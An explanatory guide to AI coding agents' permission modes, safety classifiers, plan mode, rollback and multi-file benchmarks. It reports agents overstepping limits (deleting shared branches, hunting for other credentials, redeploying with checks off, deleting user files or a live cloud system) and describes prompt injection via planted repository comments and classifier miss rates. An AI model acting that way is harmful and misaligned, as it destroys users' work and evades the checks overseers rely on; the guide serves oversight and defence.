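| Antigravity CLI | "Request-review", with no access outside the workspace | Off |

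Claude Code's default mode depends on how the user runs it. From version 2.1.302, non-interactive runs start in Manual mode, and the harness denies calls that need approval unless the user has arranged that approval in advance. Organisations can also turn auto mode off.

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that by the end of August OpenAI had retired the Codex CLI policy that let the agent run only known-safe read operations without asking. The read-only setting in the June documentation is the closest equivalent, because it requires approval for edits, commands and network access.

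The Gemini CLI entry draws on *The Cartographer*, an interactive guide on a personal site. It explains that approval and sandboxing are independent, so turning off the prompts does not remove the sandbox. The Antigravity CLI settings come from Google's tutorial *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*. It is less certain what the "request-review" setting covers. In the forum post *Antigravity CLI missing Gemini CLI features*, a user reports that the tool edited files under this setting without asking. One report cannot show whether that was intended, so new users should test the setting with a harmless edit first.

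### Does auto mode catch more than a person does?

Anthropic's strongest evidence for auto mode is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The experiment recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

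The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Having the testers check every command as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

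Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to everyday work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer is probably more alert when a command would erase a real customer database. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify a change it wanted to make. Still, a developer would have to catch more than six times as many commands as these testers did to match auto mode, so auto mode probably catches more over a long series of routine prompts. The study is much weaker evidence about someone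 who carefully reads five commands before a production release.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm it contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm that was serious enough to affect a production system and not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

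Auto mode was still optional when these sessions took place, so the people who chose it may have had different skills or worked on less sensitive systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless work in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage. The comparison supports the general direction of the experiment's results but cannot show how much harm auto mode prevented.

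Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

### When the agent does more than the user asked

A planted command is easy to recognise as dangerous. Real mistakes are often harder to spot because the action helps with the task but goes further than the user intended. Anthropic's March 2026 article gives examples adapted from its internal record of incidents:

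| Request or situation | What the agent tried to do |
|---|---|
| The user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Delete branches (separate lines of work) on the shared server |
| The user said "cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's |
| A login failed during a task | Search settings files for other credentials |
| A check failed before a deployment | Deploy again with the check turned off |
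| A script needed debugging | Post the script on a code-sharing site |

To measure how well auto mode stops such actions, Anthropic collected 52 real cases that an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed nine of them (17%), though with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

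Lowering one of those two rates tends to raise the other. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. At this stage, it missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. It then reasons at more length about the flagged actions, which clears most of the harmless ones but also lets more overreaching ones through. Without the second stage, Anthropic could have caught more overreaching actions, but the agent would have run into about 20 times as many needless blocks.

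In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not said it may force-push, which overwrites history on the server. Users can reduce this risk by naming exactly what the agent may delete or overwrite.

OpenAI has comparable figures for Auto-review, although they come from synthetic cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions, but they warn that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" because testers found ways to mislead it.

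The 17% figure is now dated. The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March, but the November documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default, and the classifier can now consider whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Anthropic's August article gives no newer miss rate for real overreaching actions, but it describes three that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors, but auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another, the user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Because Anthropic chose these examples, they show that auto mode can help but not how often it does.

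### Auto mode does not judge the code

In the March design, the agent could edit files inside the project without a classifier check. Anthropic reasoned that the user could review the edits later through version control. The November 2026 documentation describes the same arrangement, except for the protected files.

Suppose the agent changes `notify()` in the booking service to require an extra argument. It updates `send_reminders.py` but not `jobs/nudge.py`, which also calls it. The harness approves both edits because they are in the working folder. The test command is harmless, so the classifier should allow it. If no test covers `jobs/nudge.py`, the tests pass and the older job fails that night. Each approval followed auto mode's rules, because no step was destructive or sent anything outside the project.

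A few of the classifier's rules do concern code. One blocks the agent from disabling a test that guards a security feature. But no rule covers whether the files in a change are consistent with one another. The 89% from the tester study therefore doesn't measure the quality of the code, and someone still has to review the diff.

Faulty code can also now reach the main branch, the version of the code that the whole team shares, before anyone sees it. In March, the default rules blocked pushes straight to that branch. By November, they allowed pushes to any branch of the current repository except those whose names mark them as deployment targets. The server's own restrictions still apply. A user who wants to read every change before it leaves the machine can add an ask rule for `git push`, like the one in the settings file above.

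### What the user still has to protect

Production systems need the most care. When it announced the new default, Anthropic still recommended that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. To do this in Claude Code, they can press Shift+Tab in an auto mode session to switch to Manual mode. Giving the session no access to production is safer still, since the agent cannot damage a database it has no password for. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI requires the agent to stay in a sandbox, uses Auto-review, and lets it connect to expected addresses but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

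The agent often has a good reason to use passwords and keys, which many projects keep in a file called `.env`. By default, auto mode lets the agent read that file and send each key to the service it belongs to, since many tests depend on this. If the file contains the key to a live payment service, a test could therefore use that service without a permission prompt. Keeping only test keys in the project folder avoids this problem. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets anywhere other than the services they belong to.

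When Claude Code recognises a command that would delete the home folder, the working folder or a main system folder, it asks the user even in auto mode. From version 2.1.281, it refuses the command if the user does not answer within two minutes. When a command could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic says the check on deletions can miss some commands and does not replace a sandbox. These checks cannot restore rows deleted from a remote database, so the user needs a backup before the agent works on one.

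Any file in a stranger's repository could also contain text written to look like an instruction, such as a comment telling the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is possible because the agent reads the files as it works, and they reach the model as text in the same context window as the user's requests.

Claude Code has two defences against this. One program scans the results of tool calls for suspicious text and adds a warning before the model receives them. The classifier, which does not receive the hostile text, then compares any resulting action with the user's request.

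In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested current models against 72 scenarios of this kind, ten times each, in a study that Anthropic commissioned. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the automatic check stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded with their checks off, so their resistance came mostly from the models rather than from auto mode. The study did not test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

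The tools also limit how far a repository's files can loosen the agent's permissions. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would start a terminal session in auto mode or with the checks off. Codex may be read-only until the user marks the folder as trusted, and *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that an August release also blocks the use of credentials in untrusted repositories. Antigravity accepts no permissions from files inside a repository, according to wiki.enola.dev, a personal wiki.

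The question about trusting a folder therefore deserves more thought than an ordinary prompt. Before answering yes, the user should read the repository's instruction files, hooks and setup scripts, preferably in a plain text editor. If the code still has to run, running it in a container with no credentials or network access limits the damage from any instruction the user missed.

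## Agreeing a plan, stepping in and undoing

Permission settings apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot catch a change that updates three files and misses a fourth. If the agent writes a plan first, the user can check that it includes the fourth file before the agent writes any code.

Claude Code has a plan mode for this purpose, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a proposal, but does not edit the code. Small changes such as spelling fixes do not need a plan. JetBrains offers a similar mode in its agent, Junie, and recommends it when agreeing on the approach matters more than producing code quickly.

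### How plan mode works

A planned change in Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. The user types `/plan` before the request, or presses Shift+Tab until the terminal shows plan mode.
2. The agent searches the project and reads files. If auto mode is available, its classifier reviews the shell commands. Otherwise, the harness asks the user about any command that it does not recognise as read-only.
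3. The agent presents the plan. The user can press Ctrl+G to open it in a text editor and correct it directly.
4. The user approves the plan, or chooses to keep planning and types what should change.
5. After approval, the agent starts editing, either in auto mode or with the user approving each edit.

According to Anthropic, the harness blocks edits until step 5, unless the user has made available the mode that skips all checks. In sessions where that mode is available, the model is still told not to edit, but the harness does not enforce this.

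The restriction used to be looser. In December 2025, the programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code for *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) and found that the editing tools were still available during planning. Only a short prompt and repeated reminders kept the model from using them. Ronacher concluded that users could get much the same result, apart from the approval screen, by asking for a plan in an ordinary file.

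Asking for a plan in ordinary words is less dependable. In a 2025 Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one user complained that Gemini CLI, when asked only for a plan, would start the work unless told not to in capital letters.

### What a checkable plan contains

Suppose the user has fixed the duplicate emails in the booking service and now wants customers to be able to get reminders by text message. The agent might propose this:

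```
1. Add a text-message option to customer settings.
2. Update the notification code to support it.
3. Update other files as needed.
4. Test that everything works.
```

The user cannot check this plan because it names no file, function or test. The agent could have written it without opening the project. A usable plan for the same task looks more like this:

```
Behaviour: customers who choose "text" get reminders by text and
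  not by email. Everyone else, and anyone without a phone number,
  gets email.
Files to change:
  migrations/0031_reminder_channel.py (new, default "email")
  models/customer.py       store the choice
  core/messaging.py        notify() accepts channel="email"
  jobs/send_reminders.py   pass the customer's choice
  web/settings.py          show the choice
Other files that call notify(), no change needed:
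  billing/receipts.py, accounts/password.py, jobs/nudge.py
Must stay the same: receipts and password resets go by email.
Tests: text only; email by default; email if no phone number;
  existing receipt and password tests still pass.
Order: database field, notify(), reminder job, settings page.
```

The user can now search for `notify(` and compare the results with the files in the plan. If the search also finds `jobs/waiting_list.py`, the user can add it to the plan in one line. The user can also see that `channel` has a default value, so the three files that do not change should still work.

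The line about what must stay the same often depends on knowledge that is not in the code, such as an agreement with the accountants that receipts go by email. The order of the steps matters because each one should leave the service working. If the settings page came first, a customer could choose text messages before the service could send them.

A specific plan can still be wrong. The agent bases it on the same searches that later guide its edits, so any file those searches miss will be left out of both. The user should therefore run at least one search independently, as well as checking that the plan makes sense.

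Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, recommends a similar document listing the files, the order of work, the risks and the proof that the change works. It suggests asking the agent what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options it rejected. The last question is useful because the planning prompt Ronacher examined instructed the model to include only its recommended approach.

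The lesson also suggests refining the plan until an engineer who has never seen the conversation could carry it out. A plan that complete also helps the agent, since compaction may later remove the conversation in which it and the user worked out the details. Saving the approved plan in the repository as `plan.md` keeps it available and lets reviewers compare it with the diff. Any commit that departs from the plan should also update the file.

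### Why a plan may deserve more attention than a command

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This is probably in part because a plan raises questions they can answer, such as whether receipts should change, while a request to run `pytest` raises few. A plan also arrives before the agent has done the work, so rejecting it wastes little.

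The gap does not show that users were right to reject those plans, or that the final code was better. Users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which also suits someone who likes the plan but wants one more test. A user can also reject a plan over its wording and still fail to notice a missing file.

There is less evidence on whether planning first improves the result. Anthropic's lesson states that an agent with a solid plan often completes the implementation in one pass, but it gives no figures. Ronacher saw little difference in how the agent used its tools with and without plan mode, but describes the testing as limited. Neither source reports a comparison of the same tasks with and without a plan. The main argument for planning is therefore that correcting a line in a plan takes less work than correcting five files.

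### When users step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code while it works. In this study, a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so one turn can include many model calls.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

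Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures would look similar if experienced users watched less closely, because users who have turned off the prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while those who approve every command can refuse the next one. The study also does not show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

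The experienced group are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses the tool that much, rather than from practice.

Most turns were short, and the median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was steady and did not jump with each new model, which suggests that users were also giving the agent more ambitious work. All these figures predate auto mode becoming the default, so they are a poor guide to how often people approve actions by hand today.

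The reasons for stopping are more useful to someone writing a plan. In a model's classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague request.

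Much of that information could go into the plan. This matters more in Claude Code's auto mode, where Anthropic now encourages the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A user who wants to be consulted about a choice should settle it during planning or tell the agent in the request to stop and ask.

Users can interrupt an agent less often and still get better results. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

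### What the user's knowledge adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each transcript and judged who had made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

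The model also rated how well each user understood the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, not programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert on the rules a bookkeeping script must follow.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
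| Gave up with no code written, in sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

A session counted as a verified success only if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Not all of the other 67% to 72% of sessions among more knowledgeable users were therefore failures.

The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, its subject, the month, and whether the user had a software job, but it cannot show that knowledge caused the success. The two ratings also overlap, because what a user asks the agent to verify counts towards expertise, and passing tests count as evidence of success. Some link between them would appear even if knowledge made no difference.

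The largest gain came between novice and intermediate users, which is encouraging for people who know their field but do not write code. A manager who knows that receipts must go by email can correct the plan for the booking service without reading Python. But they may not notice a missing file, so a large change still needs someone who can check the code.

### Commits, branches and separate copies

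A good plan and a watchful user will not prevent every mistake, so the user needs a way back. The most dependable one for code is a Git commit, which records the state of the project's files at one moment. Before the agent starts on text reminders, the user could run:

```
git add -A
git commit -m "Before text reminders"
git worktree add -b text-reminders ../booking-texts
```

The first two commands save the current work. The third creates a branch and puts a second copy of the project's files in a folder called `booking-texts`. Git calls this copy a worktree. The agent works there while the user's own folder stays unchanged. The user can abandon the attempt by deleting the copy.

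Committing after each step of the plan lets the user undo one step and keep the rest. If the reminder job is wrong, the user can return to the commit with a working `notify()`.

In the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, one user said Claude started on an item already ticked off a to-do list and deleted a folder of finished database code. The user commits before every prompt, so the loss did not matter. Another said Claude deleted a whole file when asked to remove one function. These are anecdotes from 2025, but such losses are easy to guard against.

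Git also cannot restore edits that nobody committed, or files that the project tells it to ignore, which often include `.env` and local databases. An agent with shell access could delete the hidden `.git` folder that holds the history, so important work should also have a copy on a server. A worktree separates files but is not a sandbox, so a command can still reach other folders, and both copies may use the same database.

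### Rewind and restore

Claude Code has its own undo, which works without Git. It saves a checkpoint at each user prompt and keeps file copies for the latest 100. After running `/rewind`, the user picks an earlier prompt and restores the code, the conversation or both. Restoring the code reverts the agent's edits since that prompt and deletes any files it created.

Restoring only the code leaves the failed attempt in the context, which can help the model avoid repeating it. Restoring the conversation as well removes that record, which is useful after a misunderstanding, when the user wants to start again with a clearer request.

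Anthropic describes rewind as quick recovery within a session and not a replacement for Git. By default, Claude Code deletes the copies about 30 days after the session last saved one. A rewind also misses several kinds of change:

- It generally does not undo shell commands that delete, move or rewrite files. On its page for developers who build on Claude Code, Anthropic gives an exception for files that the agent also changed with its editing tools.
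- It does not restore most edits by subagents.
- It usually ignores changes that the user or another session made.
- It skips files that are links to other files, and shows a warning.

A partial undo can leave the project worse off than no undo. Suppose the agent creates the migration file for text reminders and then runs it, which adds a column to the test database. A rewind deletes the file but leaves the column, and the project no longer has a record of where the column came from. The user should reverse the migration before rewinding.

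Gemini CLI also has checkpoints, but the user has to turn them on in advance. The `/restore` command then returns the project's files to a saved state. Before relying on it, a user can have the agent change one throwaway file with its editing tool and another with a shell command, then check which changes `/restore` undoes. Like Claude Code's checkpoints, Gemini CLI's cannot reverse changes to a remote database or service.

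### How Gemini CLI lost a user's files in July 2025

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out Gemini CLI on Windows, asked it to tidy some folders and lost the files in them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July 2025 and points to Gupta's bug report and session record on GitHub. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) gives this account, based on Gupta's own analysis:

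1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the current folder and move its contents into a new one.
2. The agent replied, correctly, that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.
3. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
4. It ran commands to move the files into the folder that did not exist.
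5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse the moves. It could not find the files either, and reported that it had lost them.

Gupta attributes the loss to Windows renaming a file when the destination folder does not exist. Each file would then have received the same name and overwritten the one before, leaving only the last.

Several people in the Hacker News discussion doubted this. One pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name. Another noted that the session record showed no file with the expected name. A third suggested that the folder might have existed after all, one level up, where the agent did not look. Gupta wrote the analysis with help from an AI and admitted to knowing little about Windows commands. The agent said in its apology that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", but this was a guess and does not settle the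 matter.

The accounts agree that the agent did not check whether the folder existed before it moved anything. Google's tutorial *Gemini CLI Deep-Dive* explains that the harness records whether a command failed so that the model can respond. Here, either that signal did not reach the model or the model did not act on it. Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment before Mashable published its report, which Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes.

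Approving each command would probably not have saved the files, since moving files into a new folder is a reasonable request. It was dangerous only because the previous step had failed. A safer plan was for the agent to create the folder and list it, copy the files, compare the two sets, and delete the originals only after the user had checked the result. A copy elsewhere would also have limited the damage. Gupta had used a separate folder for experiments, so no other work was lost.

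### What no local copy can bring back

Mistakes on remote systems are harder to reverse. Fortune (2026) reports that a user, Grigorev, asked an AI agent to clean up duplicate resources. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent erased the live system instead. Restoring the files on the laptop would not have helped. Grigorev recovered the data with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Grigorev later wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

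For a live database, the equivalent of a commit is a backup that the agent has no permission to delete. The user should restore it once to a test system before the work begins, because an untested backup may be incomplete. Some actions cannot be undone. If the agent tests text reminders with real phone numbers, customers will receive the messages, so the plan should specify a test number or a setting that stops messages from leaving the machine.

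## How reliably agents complete changes across many files

A plan can name every file that has to change, but the agent still has to edit them all correctly. A multi-file change is correct only if the edits in the different files agree with one another. In the booking service, for example, the text-message option works only if the database field, `notify()`, the reminder job and the settings page all treat the customer's choice the same way. If the agent gets only three of the four right, some customers may receive no reminder.

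Researchers measure how reliably agents complete changes across many files by having them repeat large changes that developers made to real projects. On two such benchmarks from 2026, the best agents completed just over 40% of the changes in full. In many of the others, they did part of the work correctly and left the rest unfinished or inconsistent.

### How hidden tests score a change

Most of these benchmarks work like this:

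1. Researchers choose a change from a project's history and restore the code to its state just before that change.
2. The agent receives this old code and a description of what to do. It does not receive the reference patch (the developers' own change) or the tests that will judge its work.
3. The agent works alone until it stops or reaches a limit.
4. The researchers run two groups of tests on the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the change is right. Pass-to-pass tests already passed and must still pass, which shows that the agent has not broken something else.
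5. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

An agent that updates 11 of 12 callers of a function therefore gets the same score as one that does nothing. This scoring is reasonable for someone who wants to use the change as is, because the twelfth caller may crash. But if an agent has a resolve rate of 40%, some of its work on the other 60% of tasks may still be useful.

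### Why SWE-bench Verified says little about large changes

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python tasks used for several results in earlier sections, mostly tests small repairs. Shi, Xu and colleagues report in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) that the reference patch changes a single file in 86% of these tasks. A high score shows that an agent can find and fix a fault in one place, but is weak evidence that it can keep a dozen files consistent.

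OpenAI, which created the Verified set in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500 in the full set. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed.

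Some tests were too narrow. In one task from pylint, a code-checking program, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too broad. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests also check the fixes for two more.

OpenAI also found that answers had leaked into training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the project.

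### Refactoring a dozen files at once

A refactoring restructures code without changing its behaviour. Shi and colleagues built their benchmark from 170 refactorings in 70 projects and seven programming languages. The reference patches change 11.5 source files and 262 lines on average. Only 30% of the tasks change more than ten files, but a few very large ones raise the average. The largest task, in NASA's F Prime flight software, involves 244 files including tests.

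The agents had clearer instructions than most users give. Experts rewrote every description as a precise specification and removed tests that were too narrow or too broad. The team then ran six models in two harnesses, with limits of 300 steps and $10 per task. Mini-swe-agent is a minimal research tool, while OpenHands has more elaborate tools for editing files and running commands.

| Model | Resolved in mini-swe-agent | Resolved in OpenHands |
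|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% |

GPT-5.2 scored almost twice as high in OpenHands as in the simpler harness, mini-swe-agent. It averaged 115 steps in OpenHands and only 25 in mini-swe-agent, where it may have stopped too early. Stopping early cannot fully explain the difference between harnesses, because Qwen3.5 gained 16 points in OpenHands while taking slightly fewer steps. With 170 tasks, each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the order of the top four in OpenHands could be due to chance, but GPT-5.2's gain is far too large for chance to explain.

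Shi and colleagues also compared how many files the developers and two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, changed. The distributions were nearly the same up to about five files, but beyond that the models tended to change fewer files than the developers. Nine in ten of the developers' reference patches changed about 20 files or fewer, while nine in ten of the models' patches changed about ten or fewer.

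In what the team calls incomplete refactoring, the agents often edited the central files but left the old form in some callers, configuration files and test data.

The file counts alone do not prove that missing files caused the failures, because they compare overall distributions without separating failed attempts from successful ones, and a good change can touch fewer files than the original. The session records give this explanation some support. Failed attempts took more rounds than successful ones, and some agents repeatedly edited and reverted the same code without moving on to new files. A long session in which the list of changed files has stopped growing is a reason to check whether the agent is stuck.

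### Changes that span several repositories

Companies often keep related programs in separate repositories, such as a server and the app that connects to it. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the commercial agents Codex CLI 0.147.0 and Claude Code 2.1.139 can carry one request through all the related repositories.

The benchmark has 60 bug fixes and 60 new features. Each requires changes in two repositories, except for 13 that require changes in three. The agent receives one request and a workspace that may also contain up to 20 related repositories. It has to work out which repositories need changes, and the task counts as solved only if all of those repositories pass their tests.

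| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-sol | 42.50% | 63.64% |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.8 Max | 37.50% | 56.92% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 35.00% | 55.34% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6-sol | 32.50% | 56.92% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.67% | 47.83% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.3 | 20.00% | 39.92% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.83% | 15.81% |

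The best pair fixed at least one repository in 83.33% of tasks, but in about two tasks out of five it finished one repository and left another incomplete or wrong. A partial fix can be worse than no change, for example if an updated server sends data that the old app cannot read.

Two people on the team sorted every failure into one of three types and agreed 91.2% of the time before discussing the rest. The table gives each type's share of failures for three of the pairs.

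| Type of failure | Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Code, Opus 5 | Claude Code, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise all the necessary changes | 38% | 26% | 37% |
| Recognised a change but did not make it | 3% | 6% | 52% |
| Edited every necessary repository, but incorrectly | 59% | 68% | 10% |

Codex CLI missed part of the scope of a request involving Sentry, an error-monitoring service that publishes separate toolkits for different programming languages. The request applied to the Go, Python and Ruby toolkits, but Codex CLI took the Go toolkit to be the target and changed only that one, even though it read the Python code for reference. The Go version passed all 14 of its new tests, and the other two passed none.

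In another Sentry task, which involved the Godot game engine, Codex CLI correctly reported that the fault was in the code that called a library, but then changed the library instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash often had trouble starting. In one task, it planned both halves of a change, then made 113 read or search calls without making either.

For the stronger models, the usual problem was incorrect edits in the right repositories. One task required a program to send error details as a structured record with separate fields, but Codex CLI changed both the sender and the receiver to use plain text. Its own tests also used text, and all 18 tests in its local run passed even though both sides were wrong. Comparing the diff with a list of files would expose the Go-only change but not this one.

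### One session or one for each repository

Wang and colleagues tested whether splitting a large job into smaller ones helps, using Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol. In the joint runs, one session had access to every repository. In the separate runs, each repository that needed a change had its own session, which received the same request. They used 89 tasks whose wording suited both arrangements.

Joint runs solved 36 of the 89 tasks and separate runs solved 32. Twelve tasks were solved only in the joint runs and eight only in the separate runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Separate runs solved more of the bug fixes (13 of 29, against 10), while joint runs solved more of the features (26 of 60, against 19). The separate sessions together made about three times as many model requests.

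Separate sessions fixed 12 of the 20 repositories that joint runs had left untouched, but only five of the 53 that joint runs had edited incorrectly. The two groups may have differed in difficulty, but the pattern makes sense. Starting a session in a particular repository indicates that something there has to change, so the agent can no longer overlook it, but this doesn't correct a misunderstanding of what the change should do.

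Separate sessions also lose information. In a task from the automation tool Ansible, the joint run read one repository to find out how it stored its data, then wrote a matching database query in the other. The separate session wrote a query with the wrong table and field names. A sensible compromise is to let one session see everything, then start a new one for any repository or folder the first left out.

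### When each change builds on the last

A project rarely stops after one change, and a fault that nobody fixes becomes part of the code for the next task. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 98 "milestones", each a group of related changes that together achieve one development goal. The milestones come from seven open-source projects and change 27.4 files on average.

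The agents worked in two settings. In the independent setting, each milestone began with a correct copy of the project. In the continuous setting, the agent kept working on its own earlier code, which nobody corrected between milestones.

The main score gives partial credit. Recall is the share of the required fail-to-pass tests that the agent made pass. Precision falls as the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

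**precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)**

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a milestone has 20 fail-to-pass tests, and the agent makes 15 of them pass but breaks 10 tests that previously passed. Recall is 75% and precision is 16/26, or about 62%. The score is about 68%, but the milestone still counts as unresolved.

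Scores were over 80% when the milestones were independent. In the continuous setting, the best was 38.03%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands. The makers' own tools did as follows with their best-scoring models:

| Agent and model | Score, continuous | Milestones resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.29% | 11.57% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.88% | 9.58% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 24.25% | 13.37% |

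Gemini CLI's 13.37% was the highest resolve rate of any configuration. Most resolved milestones came early, before faults had built up. The agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but damage to existing features accumulated. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when given a correct starting point each time and 21.1% when not.

Deng and colleagues also found that, within each tool, models that read and searched more tended to score higher. The worst results came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly and seldom ran tests. These are correlations, so forcing an agent to search more might not raise its score.

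The independent setting resembles a project in which someone repairs every fault before the next task begins. No real review is that thorough, so the gap between the two settings probably overstates what review can achieve. The gap is still a good reason not to queue up ten dependent changes and check only the final result. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may introduce fewer faults.

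### What the size of a change reveals

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) examined whether failed changes look different from successful ones. Its 199 tasks ask agents to add features to Scorch, a library for calculations on large arrays of numbers, or to refactor it. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 64.8% of the tasks, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 31.7%.

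These pass rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the benchmark has no hidden tests. It runs only the project's existing tests and those the agent wrote, so an agent can pass without handling a case that neither set covers. On the other hand, agents were told not to run the test suite, which in normal use would have given them a chance to correct some mistakes.

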